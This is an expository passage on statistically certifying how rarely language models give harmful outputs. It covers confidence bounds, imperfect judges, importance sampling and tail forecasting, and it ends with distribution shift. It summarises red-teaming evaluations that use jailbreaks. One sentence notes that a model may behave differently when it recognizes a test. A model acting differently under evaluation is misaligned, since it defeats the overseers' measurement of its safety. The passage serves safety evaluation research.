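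To sample conversations at random, the researchers need an explicit distribution over them. They take 68 harmful goals involving chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime. For each goal, they generate 100 related but milder questions and link those that are similar in meaning. Four random rules turn the questions into conversations. One rule ignores the links when picking questions and sometimes adds a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's safety training. Two others follow the links, and one of them also requires the last question to be close to the goal. The fourth moves toward the goal when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses. The questions chosen by the fourth rule depend on the model's replies, but each conversation is still independent of the others, so the Clopper–Pearson method applies.

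Wang and colleagues sample 50 conversations for each goal and rule, with GPT-4o as the judge. If none of the 50 is harmful, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0 to 7.1%. This was the median result for Amazon's Nova Premier on cybercrime under two of the rules. For DeepSeek-R1, the median interval for cybercrime with jailbreaks was 72–94%. Claude Sonnet 4's median interval for cybercrime was 3–21% with jailbreaks and 20–47% when the last question had to be close to the goal. Only the distribution of conversations differed between these two Claude results.

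Testing DeepSeek-R1 on one question at a time would usually have given a lower harmful-output rate. In 157 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime goal and rule, the lower limit on its rate per conversation was more than five percentage points above its rate for separate questions. The researchers describe this comparison as rough, and a conversation gives the model several chances to fail. But users have conversations, so a rate per question is the wrong figure for them.

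These intervals apply only to conversations that the four rules produce, and language models wrote the questions. Each model also has 272 intervals, one for each combination of goal and rule. At 95% confidence, around 14 of them could miss the true rate even if every other assumption holds.

### Retraining until the model passes

Errors accumulate in the same way when a developer tests repeatedly. A model with a true rate just above 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing a test of 30,000 outputs with no harmful ones. Suppose the developer retrains the model after each failure and tests it on 30,000 new outputs. If retraining doesn't change the rate, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%.

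Reusing the same prompts is worse. Suppose 1% of all prompts always get a harmful answer. The first test finds about 300 of them, and the developer trains the model to refuse those 300. If the model learns nothing more general, a second test on the same prompts will find no harmful answers, but the rate for new prompts will still be 1%. The second result has no valid confidence level, because the developer trained the model on the test prompts.

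Beyer and colleagues demonstrate a milder form of this with a model trained to resist attacks. The model looks more robust than it is when tested on prompts from its training dataset or a similar one. They recommend that public datasets come with separate training and evaluation sets, and that their creators release new held-out prompts regularly, for example every quarter.

Fresh prompts solve the problem of fitting, but the developer also has to divide the 5% error among the attempts. With at most ten attempts, each gets 0.5%, and certifying 1 in 10,000 then takes about 53,000 clean outputs instead of 30,000. A developer who can't say how many attempts there will be can allow 2.5% for the first and halve the allowance for each later one, so the total never exceeds 5%. The first test then needs 36,887 clean outputs, and each later test needs about 6,900 more than the one before.

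### Choosing the best of several models

A developer may instead test ten candidate models once each and release one that passes. If all ten have a harmful-output rate just above 1 in 10,000 and the tests are independent, there is again a 40% chance that at least one passes. The bound for the released model is too low if it is calculated as if that model had been the only candidate.

The developer can again divide the 5% error probability among the candidates. With ten candidates, each gets 0.5%, and a test with no harmful outputs in 30,000 gives an upper bound of 0.018%, compared with 0.010% for a single model. With a hundred candidates, the bound is 0.025%. It rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the error probability. The developer can also choose the model on one sample and certify it on another, which leaves the full 5% for the second test.

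*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies these ideas to choosing instructions for guardrails, which are models that screen for attacks. The method splits the labeled examples into three separate sets. It uses the first to generate many candidate instructions, the second to select among them and certify the result, and the third for a final evaluation that the selection can't have influenced. The certificate is a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the share of attacks that the guardrail misses. Since selection and certification use the same examples, the error level has to be strict enough to cover all the candidates.

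### Stopping when the count looks good

The bound is also less reliable if the tester checks the results during the test and stops as soon as they are good enough. Suppose the tester stops after 30,000 outputs if none is harmful, and otherwise continues to 47,400, where one harmful output is acceptable, and then to 63,000, where two are. Each of these tests would be valid on its own. But a model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing at the first check, 7.6% by the second and 9.4% by the third. The chance reaches about 12% after five such checks and keeps growing, so a tester who could extend the test indefinitely would be certain to pass the model eventually.

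Broadwater proposes sampling each prompt until the estimated failure rate settles, which took about 20 to 50 answers, and says this rule preserves the reliability guarantees. The rule may save money when failures are common, but it does not preserve a bound calculated for a fixed sample size. It is also risky for rare harms, because the estimate stays at zero until the first harmful output, and sampling can stop before one appears.

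Testers who want to stop early need a sequential bound, which stays valid no matter when they look at the results. They can build one from the likelihood ratio that Kaur uses, here for a rate of 1 in 20,000 relative to 1 in 10,000. The ratio starts at 1, rises slightly with each harmless output and halves with each harmful one. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 or more, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20 (by Ville's inequality), however often the tester looks. The tester can therefore certify the model as soon as the ratio reaches 20.

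The sequential test takes about 59,900 outputs if none are harmful, twice as many as the fixed test, and each harmful output adds about 13,900. Comparing 1 in 10,000 with 1 in 100,000 instead reduces the total to about 33,300 if none are harmful, but each harmful output then adds about 25,600. The tester has to choose the lower rate before starting. Sequential bounds are also useful for monitoring after release, when the number of outputs isn't known in advance.

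### Harm that the judge misses

All of this assumes correct labels. In practice the judge has a sensitivity s, the probability of flagging an output that really is harmful, and a false-positive rate f, the probability of flagging a harmless one. If r is the true harmful-output rate, the judge flags a share

j = s × r + f × (1 − r)

of all outputs. The bounds of the previous section apply to j, while the developer wants to know r.

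Suppose the judge flags none of 30,000 independent outputs. To check the judge, the tester gives it 50 outputs that people have found to be harmful, and it flags 40 of them. Both results are subject to chance, so the tester divides the 5% error equally between them:

1. With 2.5% error, the upper bound on the judged rate j is 1 − 0.025^(1/30,000), or 0.0123%.
2. With 2.5% error, the lower Clopper–Pearson bound on the sensitivity s is 66.3%.
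3. False positives can only add flags, so s × r is at most j. The true rate r is therefore at most 0.0123% / 0.663, which is 0.0186%, or about 1 in 5,400.

With a perfect judge, the same test would give a bound of 0.01%. Dividing that by the judge's observed sensitivity of 80% gives 0.0125%, which is too low because it ignores the uncertainty in the sensitivity estimate. Checking the judge on more known harmful outputs would lower the bound a little, to about 0.016% if it caught 400 of 500. With the original check, in which the judge caught 40 of 50, the tester needs about 55,700 outputs without a flag to certify 0.01%.

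### Correcting for false alarms

When the judge does flag some outputs, the tester can solve the equation for r:

r = (j − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. The paper estimates s and f from a calibration set, a smaller set of outputs that people have also labeled, and derives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both this set and the test set. In one of its examples, restated in terms of harm, the judge catches 70% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, so it overstates harmful-output rates below 25% and understates rates above that.

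The correction is of little use for very rare harms. Suppose f is only 0.1% and the model's harmful-output rate is 1 in 10,000. In 30,000 outputs, the judge will raise about 30 false alarms and flag at most about three harmful outputs. To subtract the false alarms, the tester would need to know f extremely precisely. In the variance formula of Lee and colleagues, the error in f contributes roughly f(1 − f) divided by the number of harmless outputs in the calibration set. Reducing that part of the standard error to 0.003% would take about 1.1 million harmless outputs with human labels. Having people read the 30 or so flagged outputs and discard the false alarms takes far less work. That leaves only the harm that the judge missed, which the tester can handle as in the example above.

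*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a certification method that also estimates the judge's two error rates from a small human-labeled set, then adjusts the pass mark for the large set that only the judge has labeled. The adjustment keeps the probability of certifying an unsafe model below a chosen level for finite samples, even though the judge's error rates are uncertain.

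### A judge's accuracy depends on what it judges

Such corrections need the judge's sensitivity on the model under test, which may differ from its sensitivity on another model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures judges by s − f, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On answers to biology exam questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for another, and the second value is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The correction divides by J, so when J is small, small calibration errors become large ones. In one comparison, using the same calibration for both models made the better model appear worse, with high confidence.

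Those judges were grading exam answers, but judges of harm have similar problems. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on 5,269,564 outputs. The measured rate of successful attacks differed between the judges by up to 25% for particular attacks and by up to 24% across models, even though all four models derive from Mistral 7B.

High overall agreement between judges can hide this. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label the same 35,005 answers, and they agreed on 89%, mostly plain refusals. Of the 2,915 answers that Claude labeled as full compliance, Llama gave the same label to only 49% and called 32% refusals. Of the 1,955 answers that Llama labeled as compliant, Claude called only 6 refusals. There were no human labels to show which judge was right, but a tester using Llama would have found less harm than one using Claude.

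A small random check has the same weakness. Broadwater reviewed 100 randomly chosen labels by hand. The judge labeled 1.3% and 5.4% of outputs harmful for the two models with published breakdowns, so a random 100 would contain only a handful of harmful outputs, too few to estimate sensitivity. Broadwater therefore recommends a further check focused on borderline cases.

People also have to agree on what the judge should count as a failure. In the same data, the model Gemma 3N fails 4.3 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B if only harmful answers count. The ratio is 11.4 if answers that fail to refuse a harmful request count too, and 2.5 if incoherent ones are added.

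### Why new kinds of harm escape

Sensitivity is an average over kinds of harm, so the 50 harmful outputs in the example are a fair check only if they are a random sample of the harmful outputs that the model produces. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, people would have to read about 500,000 outputs to find 50. Testers therefore collect harmful outputs from earlier models, public datasets or deliberate attacks. These examples cover kinds of harm that somebody has already recognized, which makes the judge's sensitivity look better than it is. It will look even better if the judge itself helped to find the examples.

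Suppose the judge catches 80% of these familiar harms but only 5% of a new kind, perhaps because the new harms are in a language missing from its training data. Beyer and colleagues note that developers train and evaluate judges mostly on English text, and that new attacks and defenses can push a model's answers well outside a judge's training data. If half of the model's harmful outputs are of the new kind, the judge's true sensitivity is 42.5%, below the assumed lower bound of 66.3%. The 30,000 unflagged outputs then support a bound of 0.029% instead of 0.0186%. If all of the harmful outputs are of the new kind, the bound is 0.25%.

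Beyer and colleagues suggest that anyone who introduces a new attack or defense should check about 100 of the judge's decisions by hand. This will expose a judge that has broken down completely, but not one that overlooks a rare harm. To catch the rare harm, people would have to read a random sample of the outputs that the judge did not flag, and the rule of three applies to that sample too. If they read 3,000 outputs and find nothing harmful, up to 0.1% of the unflagged outputs could still be harmful.

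## Can much rarer harms be bounded without millions of samples?

To certify by random sampling that a model's harmful-output rate is at most one in a million, a tester needs about three million outputs, all harmless. A developer may want a rate that low because even one in a million means 1,000 harmful outputs a day at a billion queries a day. Several newer methods can assess very small probabilities with far fewer samples, but most don't produce the upper bound that certification requires. Some give an estimate, which may be too high or too low. Others give a lower bound, which can show that a model is unsafe but can't show that it is safe.

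### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

Suppose a model answers a certain prompt harmfully once in 10,000 times. A tester who samples 500 answers has only a 5% chance of seeing a harmful one. Importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events, draws the answers from an altered model that misbehaves often and then corrects for the alteration. Each answer y gets a weight

w(y) = p(y) / q(y),

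where p(y) is the probability that the original model gives that answer and q(y) is the probability that the altered model does. The tester can calculate both. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and multiplying these along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. The estimated harm rate is the total weight of the harmful answers divided by the number of answers drawn.

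Suppose the altered model answers harmfully 20% of the time and gives each harmful answer 2,000 times as often as the original. Every harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0005. About 100 of 500 answers will be harmful, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the original model's true rate. The standard error is about 9% of that rate. Sampling from the original model would take about 1.25 million answers to reach the same precision.

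In practice, the reduction in samples is smaller, because the weights differ between answers and a few large ones can dominate the total. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tried the method on five open models. They altered each model's internal activity so that it refused less often, and kept the altered version close to the original by blending the two. They used a tenth of the test requests to choose the strength of alteration that they expected to give the least variable estimates. They then drew 1,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests and compared the estimates with the rates in 10,000 answers from the original model.

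The two mostly agreed, and the researchers put the saving at 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always picked the most likely next token. When it sampled 10,000 ordinary answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

The evidence that the estimates are accurate is weaker for the rarest harms. Angell and colleagues plot the errors without giving figures, and they leave out every request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary answers, which removes 82% of the requests for the model Olmo 3 7B. The comparison is also imprecise for rates around 1 in 10,000. One harmful answer in 10,000 gives a two-sided 95% interval from 0.00025% to 0.056%, so an estimate could be wrong by a factor of five and still look compatible.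 Some of the estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to check by ordinary sampling.

An estimate for one request is also a poor guide to the rates for similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated harm rate rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. For another request, to Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from exactly zero to 14%.

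### A kind of harm that the altered model rarely produces

Importance sampling can underestimate the harmful-output rate if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harm. Suppose the original model gives openly harmful answers 0.006% of the time and subtly dangerous advice 0.004% of the time, for a total of 0.01%. The altered model gives openly harmful answers 20% of the time, but subtly dangerous advice only 0.002% of the time.

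In 99% of tests with 500 answers, no dangerous advice appears. The estimate is then about 0.006%, with a small standard error, and the developer can't tell from the data that 40% of the harm is missing. In the other 1% of tests, dangerous advice usually appears once, with a weight of 2, and raises the estimate to about 0.41%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many tests is correct, but a developer who runs one test will almost certainly get a figure that is too low. If the altered model never gives dangerous advice, even the average is wrong, and more samples don't correct it.

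Angell and colleagues require that the altered model be able to produce every answer that the original can, and they ensure this by blending in the original model's token probabilities. But if half of each token's probability comes from the original model, a 100-token answer is only guaranteed to keep 0.5^100 of its original probability, which is less than 1 in 10^30.

A tester who wants an upper bound can instead blend whole answers, tossing a coin before each one to choose between the original model and the altered one. The blend gives every answer at least half its original probability, so no weight exceeds 2. If n such answers are all harmless, the upper bound on the original model's rate is about 6/n, twice the 3/n from ordinary sampling. Importance sampling therefore improves the estimate of harms that the altered model produces, but it doesn't lower the upper bound unless the tester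 assumes that the altered model produces every harm the original does. Analysts can use similar weights to correct for a change in the mix of users.

### Forecasting the worst query

The rarest failures may come from rare queries rather than from rare answers to ordinary ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous the worst of many future queries will be. For each query, they measure the probability p that a random answer shows the harmful behavior. The average of p over all queries is the harmful-output rate. The maximum matters too, because a user who finds a query with p = 1% and repeats it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting a harmful answer.

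The forecast takes four steps:

1. Convert each p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test, and note for each the share S of test queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit the straight line log S = aψ + b through these ten points. The slope a is negative.
4. For a deployment of n queries, find the score on the line where S = 1/n, since about one query in n should score higher.

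The forecast score and the corresponding probability are

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a and p(n) = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

On this line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies log p by the same factor. Suppose p is at least 10^−6 for the worst 1% of test queries and at least 10^−4 for the worst 0.1%. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so the factor is two-thirds. If the line continues to hold, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a p of about 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^−1.78, or 1.7%.

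To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This takes little compute to calculate, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

The forecasts missed the true maximum by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by a factor of about 250 (2.4 orders). With 1,000 test queries, the average error fell to a factor of 16 to 29, depending on deployment size. Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a fixed danger level were more accurate, off by a factor of about six on average.

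In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecast maximum differed from the actual maximum by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For certification, the direction of the error matters more than its size. Forecasts of how likely the worst query is to produce a particular harmful sentence were too low 34% of the time, whereas a 95% upper bound may be too low at most 5% of the time. The forecasts are estimates without uncertainty ranges, which the researchers list as future work.

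The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of those values approaches one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the line is straight far enough out in the tail. They support this choice with their results and an analogy to how language models improve with training.

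The line is sensitive to the few queries that determine it. In the example, if the worst 0.1% of test queries had a p of 10^−4.5 instead of 10^−4, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1.7% to 0.3%. A more serious problem is that the tail may contain something unlike the rest of the data. Suppose 1 query in 50,000 uses a trick that always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing it, in which case the ten highest scores would be unaffected and the forecast for the worst query would still be 1.7%. A deployment of 100,000 queries has an 86% chance of including the trick, which would make the true figure 100%.

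Angell and colleagues make a similar prediction without fitting a line. If F(τ) is the share of test queries whose harm probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. This formula worked well when they used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the other 70%, but the test was easy because nearly all of the 70% were rewordings of requests in the first group. The formula also gives zero chance of finding a query worse than the worst test query, which is the case Jones and colleagues want to forecast.

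### Adding up exact probabilities

For a single prompt, a tester can bound the probability of harm without random sampling. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the model gives the probability of each branch. Suppose a search of the tree has found harmless answers with a total probability of 90% and harmful ones with a total of 2%, leaving 8% for answers it has not finished. The probability of harm is then between 2%, if every unfinished answer is harmless, and 10%, if every one is harmful. These bounds have no confidence level because nothing was sampled, but they still depend on how the judge classifies the answers.

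Nazeri and colleagues use this method only for the lower bound. They direct the search toward branches that look harmful and add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find. If the search misses some, the sum is too low but is still a valid lower bound. For the upper bound, they use random sampling and the Clopper–Pearson method.

With a limit of 1,000 generated tokens, the two bounds are far apart. For a question to Phi-4 about the ingredients of an explosive, the lower bound at temperature 1 was about 3 in 10^14 and the upper bound was 26–28%, because 1,000 tokens allow only about a dozen sampled answers. For a similar question to Llama 3.2 3B, the bounds were about 4 in 10 million and 5.2%. Each experiment covered ten combinations of sampling settings and took about an hour on one high-end graphics processor.

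A lower bound that holds with certainty may still be too low to matter in practice. If users asked the Phi-4 question a billion times a day, a rate of 3 in 10^14 would produce one harmful answer in about 90 years. The true rate could be much higher, but the developer can't tell from the lower bound whether it is. The judge was also crude. In three of the four experiments, it counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three listed words, even if the answer was a warning.

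In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) give upper and lower bounds on the probability. Their program always extends the most probable unfinished answer. They prove that no other order resolves every answer above a chosen probability in fewer forward passes (runs of the model that each give next-token probabilities). A tester can stop at any time and still have valid bounds.

They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three sets of 300 prompts, designed to draw out private email addresses, insecure code or toxic text. They called a prompt risky if the program proved that the probability of harm was above 10%, and safe if it proved that it was at most 10%. On the toxicity prompts, Qwen3-4B had an average probability of harm between 9% and 32%. The program classed 142 of these prompts as safe and 54 as risky, and left 104 undecided. For Llama 3.3 70B, it classed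 279 as risky and only one as safe.

Across the five models, the program proved 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts risky as a comparison method that found answers by random sampling, while using less than a quarter as many forward passes. For insecure code, the ratio was only 1.2. The program took about two minutes per prompt on average.

Proving that harm is rare takes much more work than proving that it is common. To certify a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 for one prompt, the search would have to find harmless answers with a total probability of at least 99.99%. Wadhwa and colleagues limit answers to 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words. To save memory, their program sets aside the least likely tokens, around 1% of the probability at each step, and treats them as possibly harmful. Over 32 steps, this alone can leave more than a quarter of the probability unresolved.

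Keeping those tokens would make the search much longer. With just two equally likely choices at each of 32 steps, there would be 4.3 billion answers to check, and chatbots often write hundreds of tokens. For models that reason at length before they answer, Wadhwa and colleagues sample the reasoning at random and bound only the final answer, so the result doesn't cover everything the model might do.

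Calculating the exact probability of harm for each tested prompt removes the need to sample repeated answers to it, but doesn't reveal the harmful-output rate over all prompts. If 300 prompts show no harm, the tester can still only bound that rate at 0.99%. Certifying a bound of 0.01% takes about 30,000 different prompts.

Wadhwa and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method to extend their results to a whole distribution of prompts. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in their email distribution are risky for each of the five models. This is a lower bound on the risk, so it can't be used to certify a model as safe.

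### The number of answers before the first unsafe one

A tester can also ask how many times a user could repeat a prompt before the model gives an unsafe answer. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, call this number T and calculate a lower limit L(X) for each prompt X. They aim for

Pr[ T ≥ L(X) | calibration data ] ≥ 90%

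for most sets of calibration data that the tester might have drawn. This has the form of a tolerance limit, with a content of 90% and a separately chosen confidence. It is therefore a guarantee for the sample in hand, but the 90% is an average over prompts and need not hold for any particular one.

T is hard to measure because most runs end before anything unsafe happens. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with most patients still alive. They don't know when those patients will die, only that each survived to the end of the trial. Davidov and colleagues adapt the statistical methods for such incomplete records.

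They first train a model to predict, for any prompt, how many answers are likely to come before an unsafe one. They then check the predictions on separate calibration prompts. To save samples, they test only some of these prompts, chosen at random with known probabilities, and give more weight to those that were less likely to be chosen, so a prompt with a one in four chance counts four times. They then choose the least cautious prediction level for which the estimated share of limits that are too high is at most 10%, both at that level and at every more cautious one. The tester has to decide how many answers to draw before seeing any of them, because drawing more after a suspicious answer would bias the check.

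In the main experiment, the small model Llama 3.2 1B completed 99,442 sentence openings, and an automatic toxicity classifier judged the completions. The limits held for close to 90% of the test prompts at every sampling budget. A method that chose the number of answers without considering the prompt was unreliable at small budgets.

The experiment still used about 30 million outputs, about 25 million of them to train the predictor. Once the predictor is trained, it needs only one run to give a limit for a new prompt.

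The formal guarantee is also looser than the measured result. It subtracts a margin from the 90%, which depends on the number m of calibration prompts, the largest weight γ and the allowed error δ:

√( (2γ² + 5) × log(1/δ) / m ).

With about 19,900 calibration prompts and 95% confidence, the guaranteed share is 87% if no weight exceeds 1 and 81% if weights can reach 5. The tester would need about two billion calibration prompts to shrink the margin to 0.01 percentage points, so the guarantee is no use for a content of 99.99%.

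It also doesn't bound the harmful-output rate. Suppose the limit is 1,000 answers for every prompt, 10% of prompts get an unsafe answer at the first attempt, and the rest never get one. The limit holds for 90% of prompts, as guaranteed, but the harmful-output rate is 10%. Davidov and colleagues also warn against assuming that the 90% holds for prompts selected for having the highest limits.

The method doesn't require successive answers to a prompt to be independent, so it can cover a user who changes tactics after each refusal, provided the calibration runs include the same behavior. The prompts must still come independently from the same distribution as those in deployment.

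### The argument from ultra-reliable software

Two papers from 1993 address a similar problem in engineering, arguing that testing alone can't show that safety-critical software is reliable enough. Both use aircraft control as a leading example, where the target is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that the tests would take too long. By the rule of three, certifying the aircraft target with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Even 10,000 copies running in parallel would need 34 years.

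Butler and Finelli also reject combining several separately written programs by taking a vote among their outputs. A few moderately reliable programs would make a very reliable system if they failed independently, but programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Measuring how often the programs fail together takes as much testing as certifying the whole system.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give a Bayesian version of the argument. Someone who starts without a strong opinion and sees a system run for some time without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for as long again. For a language model, if all harm rates seemed equally likely at first, then after 30,000 harmless outputs there is a 50% chance that the next 30,000 are all harmless, and about a 1 in 33,000 chance that the next billion are. To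 be much more confident, the observer needs strong evidence from outside the test, and Littlewood and Strigini doubt that the usual sources, such as a careful development process, can supply it.

The newer methods differ in what they need besides test results.

| Method | Result | Applies to | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Estimate | One prompt | The altered model produces every kind of harm often enough |
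| Tail forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Estimate | Worst of n queries | The trend continues beyond the test data |
| Search for harmful answers (Nazeri and colleagues) | Certain lower bound | One prompt | The judge is right |
| Search from the likeliest answers down (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Certain lower and upper bounds | One prompt, short answers | The judge is right |
| Time to first unsafe answer (Davidov and colleagues) | Lower limit on the number of answers | 90% of cases, averaged over prompts | New prompts come from the same distribution |

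These methods answer part of Butler and Finelli's 1993 argument, which assumed that a tester learns only whether each run failed, so measuring a tiny failure probability means waiting for failures. With a language model, a tester can also calculate the probability of each answer. If they find a harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 10^14, they can measure that probability without waiting for the model to give the answer by chance. Tests of language models are also faster than flight tests, and three million outputs, though expensive, don't take centuries to generate.

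An upper bound has to allow for every failure that nobody has seen, and a complete search can do so only for short answers to one prompt. The other methods for very low rates assume something about what the test missed, and this assumption plays the same role as the strong prior belief in Littlewood and Strigini's argument. Such assumptions are hard to check for the same reason that Butler and Finelli gave for programs that vote. To confirm that the trend that Jones and colleagues found continues to the worst query in a million, a tester would have to measure about a million queries.

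## Why can a correct bound fail when deployment inputs differ, and by how much?

Suppose a developer has avoided every fault described so far and found no harm in 30,000 outputs. The upper bound of 0.01% is then sound, but only for inputs from the test distribution P. Users send inputs from the deployment distribution Q, and the harmful-output rate on those inputs can be many times higher, even if the model responds to any given input as it would have in the test.

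### The likelihood ratio

Let h(x) be the probability that the model answers input x harmfully. The two rates are averages of the same h over two different mixes of inputs:

r(P) = Σ P(x) h(x) and r(Q) = Σ Q(x) h(x).

The likelihood ratio of an input is the number of times more common it is in deployment than in the test:

v(x) = Q(x) / P(x).

(Kaur's likelihood ratio compared two possible harm rates. This one compares two populations of inputs.) Every input that the test can draw satisfies Q(x) = P(x) v(x), so if deployment brings no other inputs,

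r(Q) = Σ P(x) v(x) h(x) = E_P[ v(x) J(x, y) ].

So the deployment rate is the average, over the test distribution, of the ratio times the harm label. The ratio averages 1 over the test distribution because the shares in Q add up to 100%. If users move from spreadsheet questions to recipe questions and the model is equally harmless on both, the rate stays the same. It rises when inputs that the model handles badly become more common.

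*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) uses a simple shift that also suits the test of 30,000 outputs. One group makes up 0.05% of the test inputs. In deployment, 99% of inputs follow the test mix and the other 1% all come from this group, so its share rises to 0.99 × 0.05% + 1%, or about 1.05%. The likelihood ratio is about 21 for the group and 0.99 for everyone else.

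About 15 of the 30,000 test outputs answer the group's inputs. Suppose the model responds harmfully to 10% of the group's inputs and to no others. The harmful-output rate in the test distribution is then 0.005%, so the test has a 22% chance of containing no harmful outputs. If it contains none, the resulting bound of 0.01% is correct for the test distribution. In deployment the rate is 0.105%, about ten times the bound. A billion deployment outputs would include about a million harmful ones, rather than the maximum of 100,000 implied by the bound.

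It could be worse. If h_A is the group's own harmful-output rate, then

r(Q) = 0.99 × r(P) + 0.01 × h_A.

If the harmful-output rate on test inputs, r(P), is at most 0.01% and the group makes up 0.05% of those inputs, the harmful-output rate within the group, h_A, can be as high as 20%. The deployment rate is then 0.21%, 21 times the test bound.

### Changed behavior and new inputs

The formula with v assumes that h is the same in the test and in deployment, so that only the mix of inputs changes. This is called covariate shift. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) gives an example from a study of HIV risk in South Africa, using data from urban and rural communities to make predictions for communities on the edges of cities. The prevalence of HIV on the edges of cities differs from that in the urban and rural communities, but people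 with the same characteristics appear to face similar risks in both sets of communities.

A developer can easily break this assumption by giving the model a new standing instruction, a search tool or a higher temperature, any of which may change how it answers the same prompt. If users send the same prompts as before, all the ratios are 1, but the harmful-output rate can still take any value. The assumption also fails if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. The tester can sometimes restore the assumption by including more in the input, such as the standing instruction and the earlier conversation, but then many deployment inputs no longer match anything in the test distribution.

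Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, doubt that pure covariate shifts are any more plausible than other shifts, especially if something unobserved affects the outcome. With harm labels, the unobserved factor may be who the user is. A question about the lethal dose of a medicine may come mostly from nurses during testing and more often from people in crisis after release. The same answer to the same question is then more likely to do harm.

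Some deployment inputs never occur in the test distribution, so P(x) = 0 and the ratio is infinite. Two models could behave identically on every input the test can draw, while one refuses all other inputs and the other answers all of them harmfully. A test of any size gives the same results with the same probabilities for both models, so any method must give them the same bound. For the second model, the only correct upper bound on those other inputs is 100%. If 1% of deployment inputs are in a language that the test left out, the test cannot rule out harmful answers to all of them, which would make up 1% of all outputs.

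*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses an image classifier that fails in this way. The classifier learned to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 using images in which the first group was always green and the second always red. It classified such images perfectly but failed when the researchers swapped the colors, because it had relied on color more than on shape. Testing it on more digits in the original colors would not have exposed the problem.

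"New" here means impossible under P, not just missing from the sample. If testers always draw from the same 500 prompts, every other prompt has probability zero under P, so almost all deployment inputs are new. The result applies beyond those 500 prompts only if they are themselves a random sample from some larger population. That is plausible for prompts taken from a log of past conversations, but hard to argue for prompts that a few evaluators wrote.

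### Four descriptions of the same shift

Before release, a developer usually doesn't know which group will grow. They may still assume that deployment won't differ from the test by more than a certain amount, and work out the highest harmful-output rate that such a shift could cause. Statisticians measure the distance between two distributions with divergences, and that rate depends heavily on which divergence the developer picks.

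To bound the harmful-output rate in deployment, we only need to distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones. Let p be the harmful-output rate in the test distribution and q the rate in deployment. By the data-processing inequality, reducing each output to "harmful" or "harmless" can't increase the divergence between the two distributions. So if the full distributions differ by at most some amount, the two-outcome distributions with harmful rates p and q differ by at most that amount too. Cauchois and colleagues prove, for a large family of divergences, that the largest possible q depends only on p and the size of the shift. A shift reaches this maximum if it makes every harmful output q/p times as common and the harmless ones slightly rarer.

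For small rates, q increases with p in each formula below. The tester can therefore use the upper bound of 0.01% for p, and the result still holds with 95% confidence.

The simplest description of the shift is its largest likelihood ratio, which is 20.99 here. No harmful output becomes more than 20.99 times as common, so q is at most 20.99 × 0.01%, or 0.21%.

The chi-squared divergence is the average of (v − 1)² over the test distribution. For the running example it is

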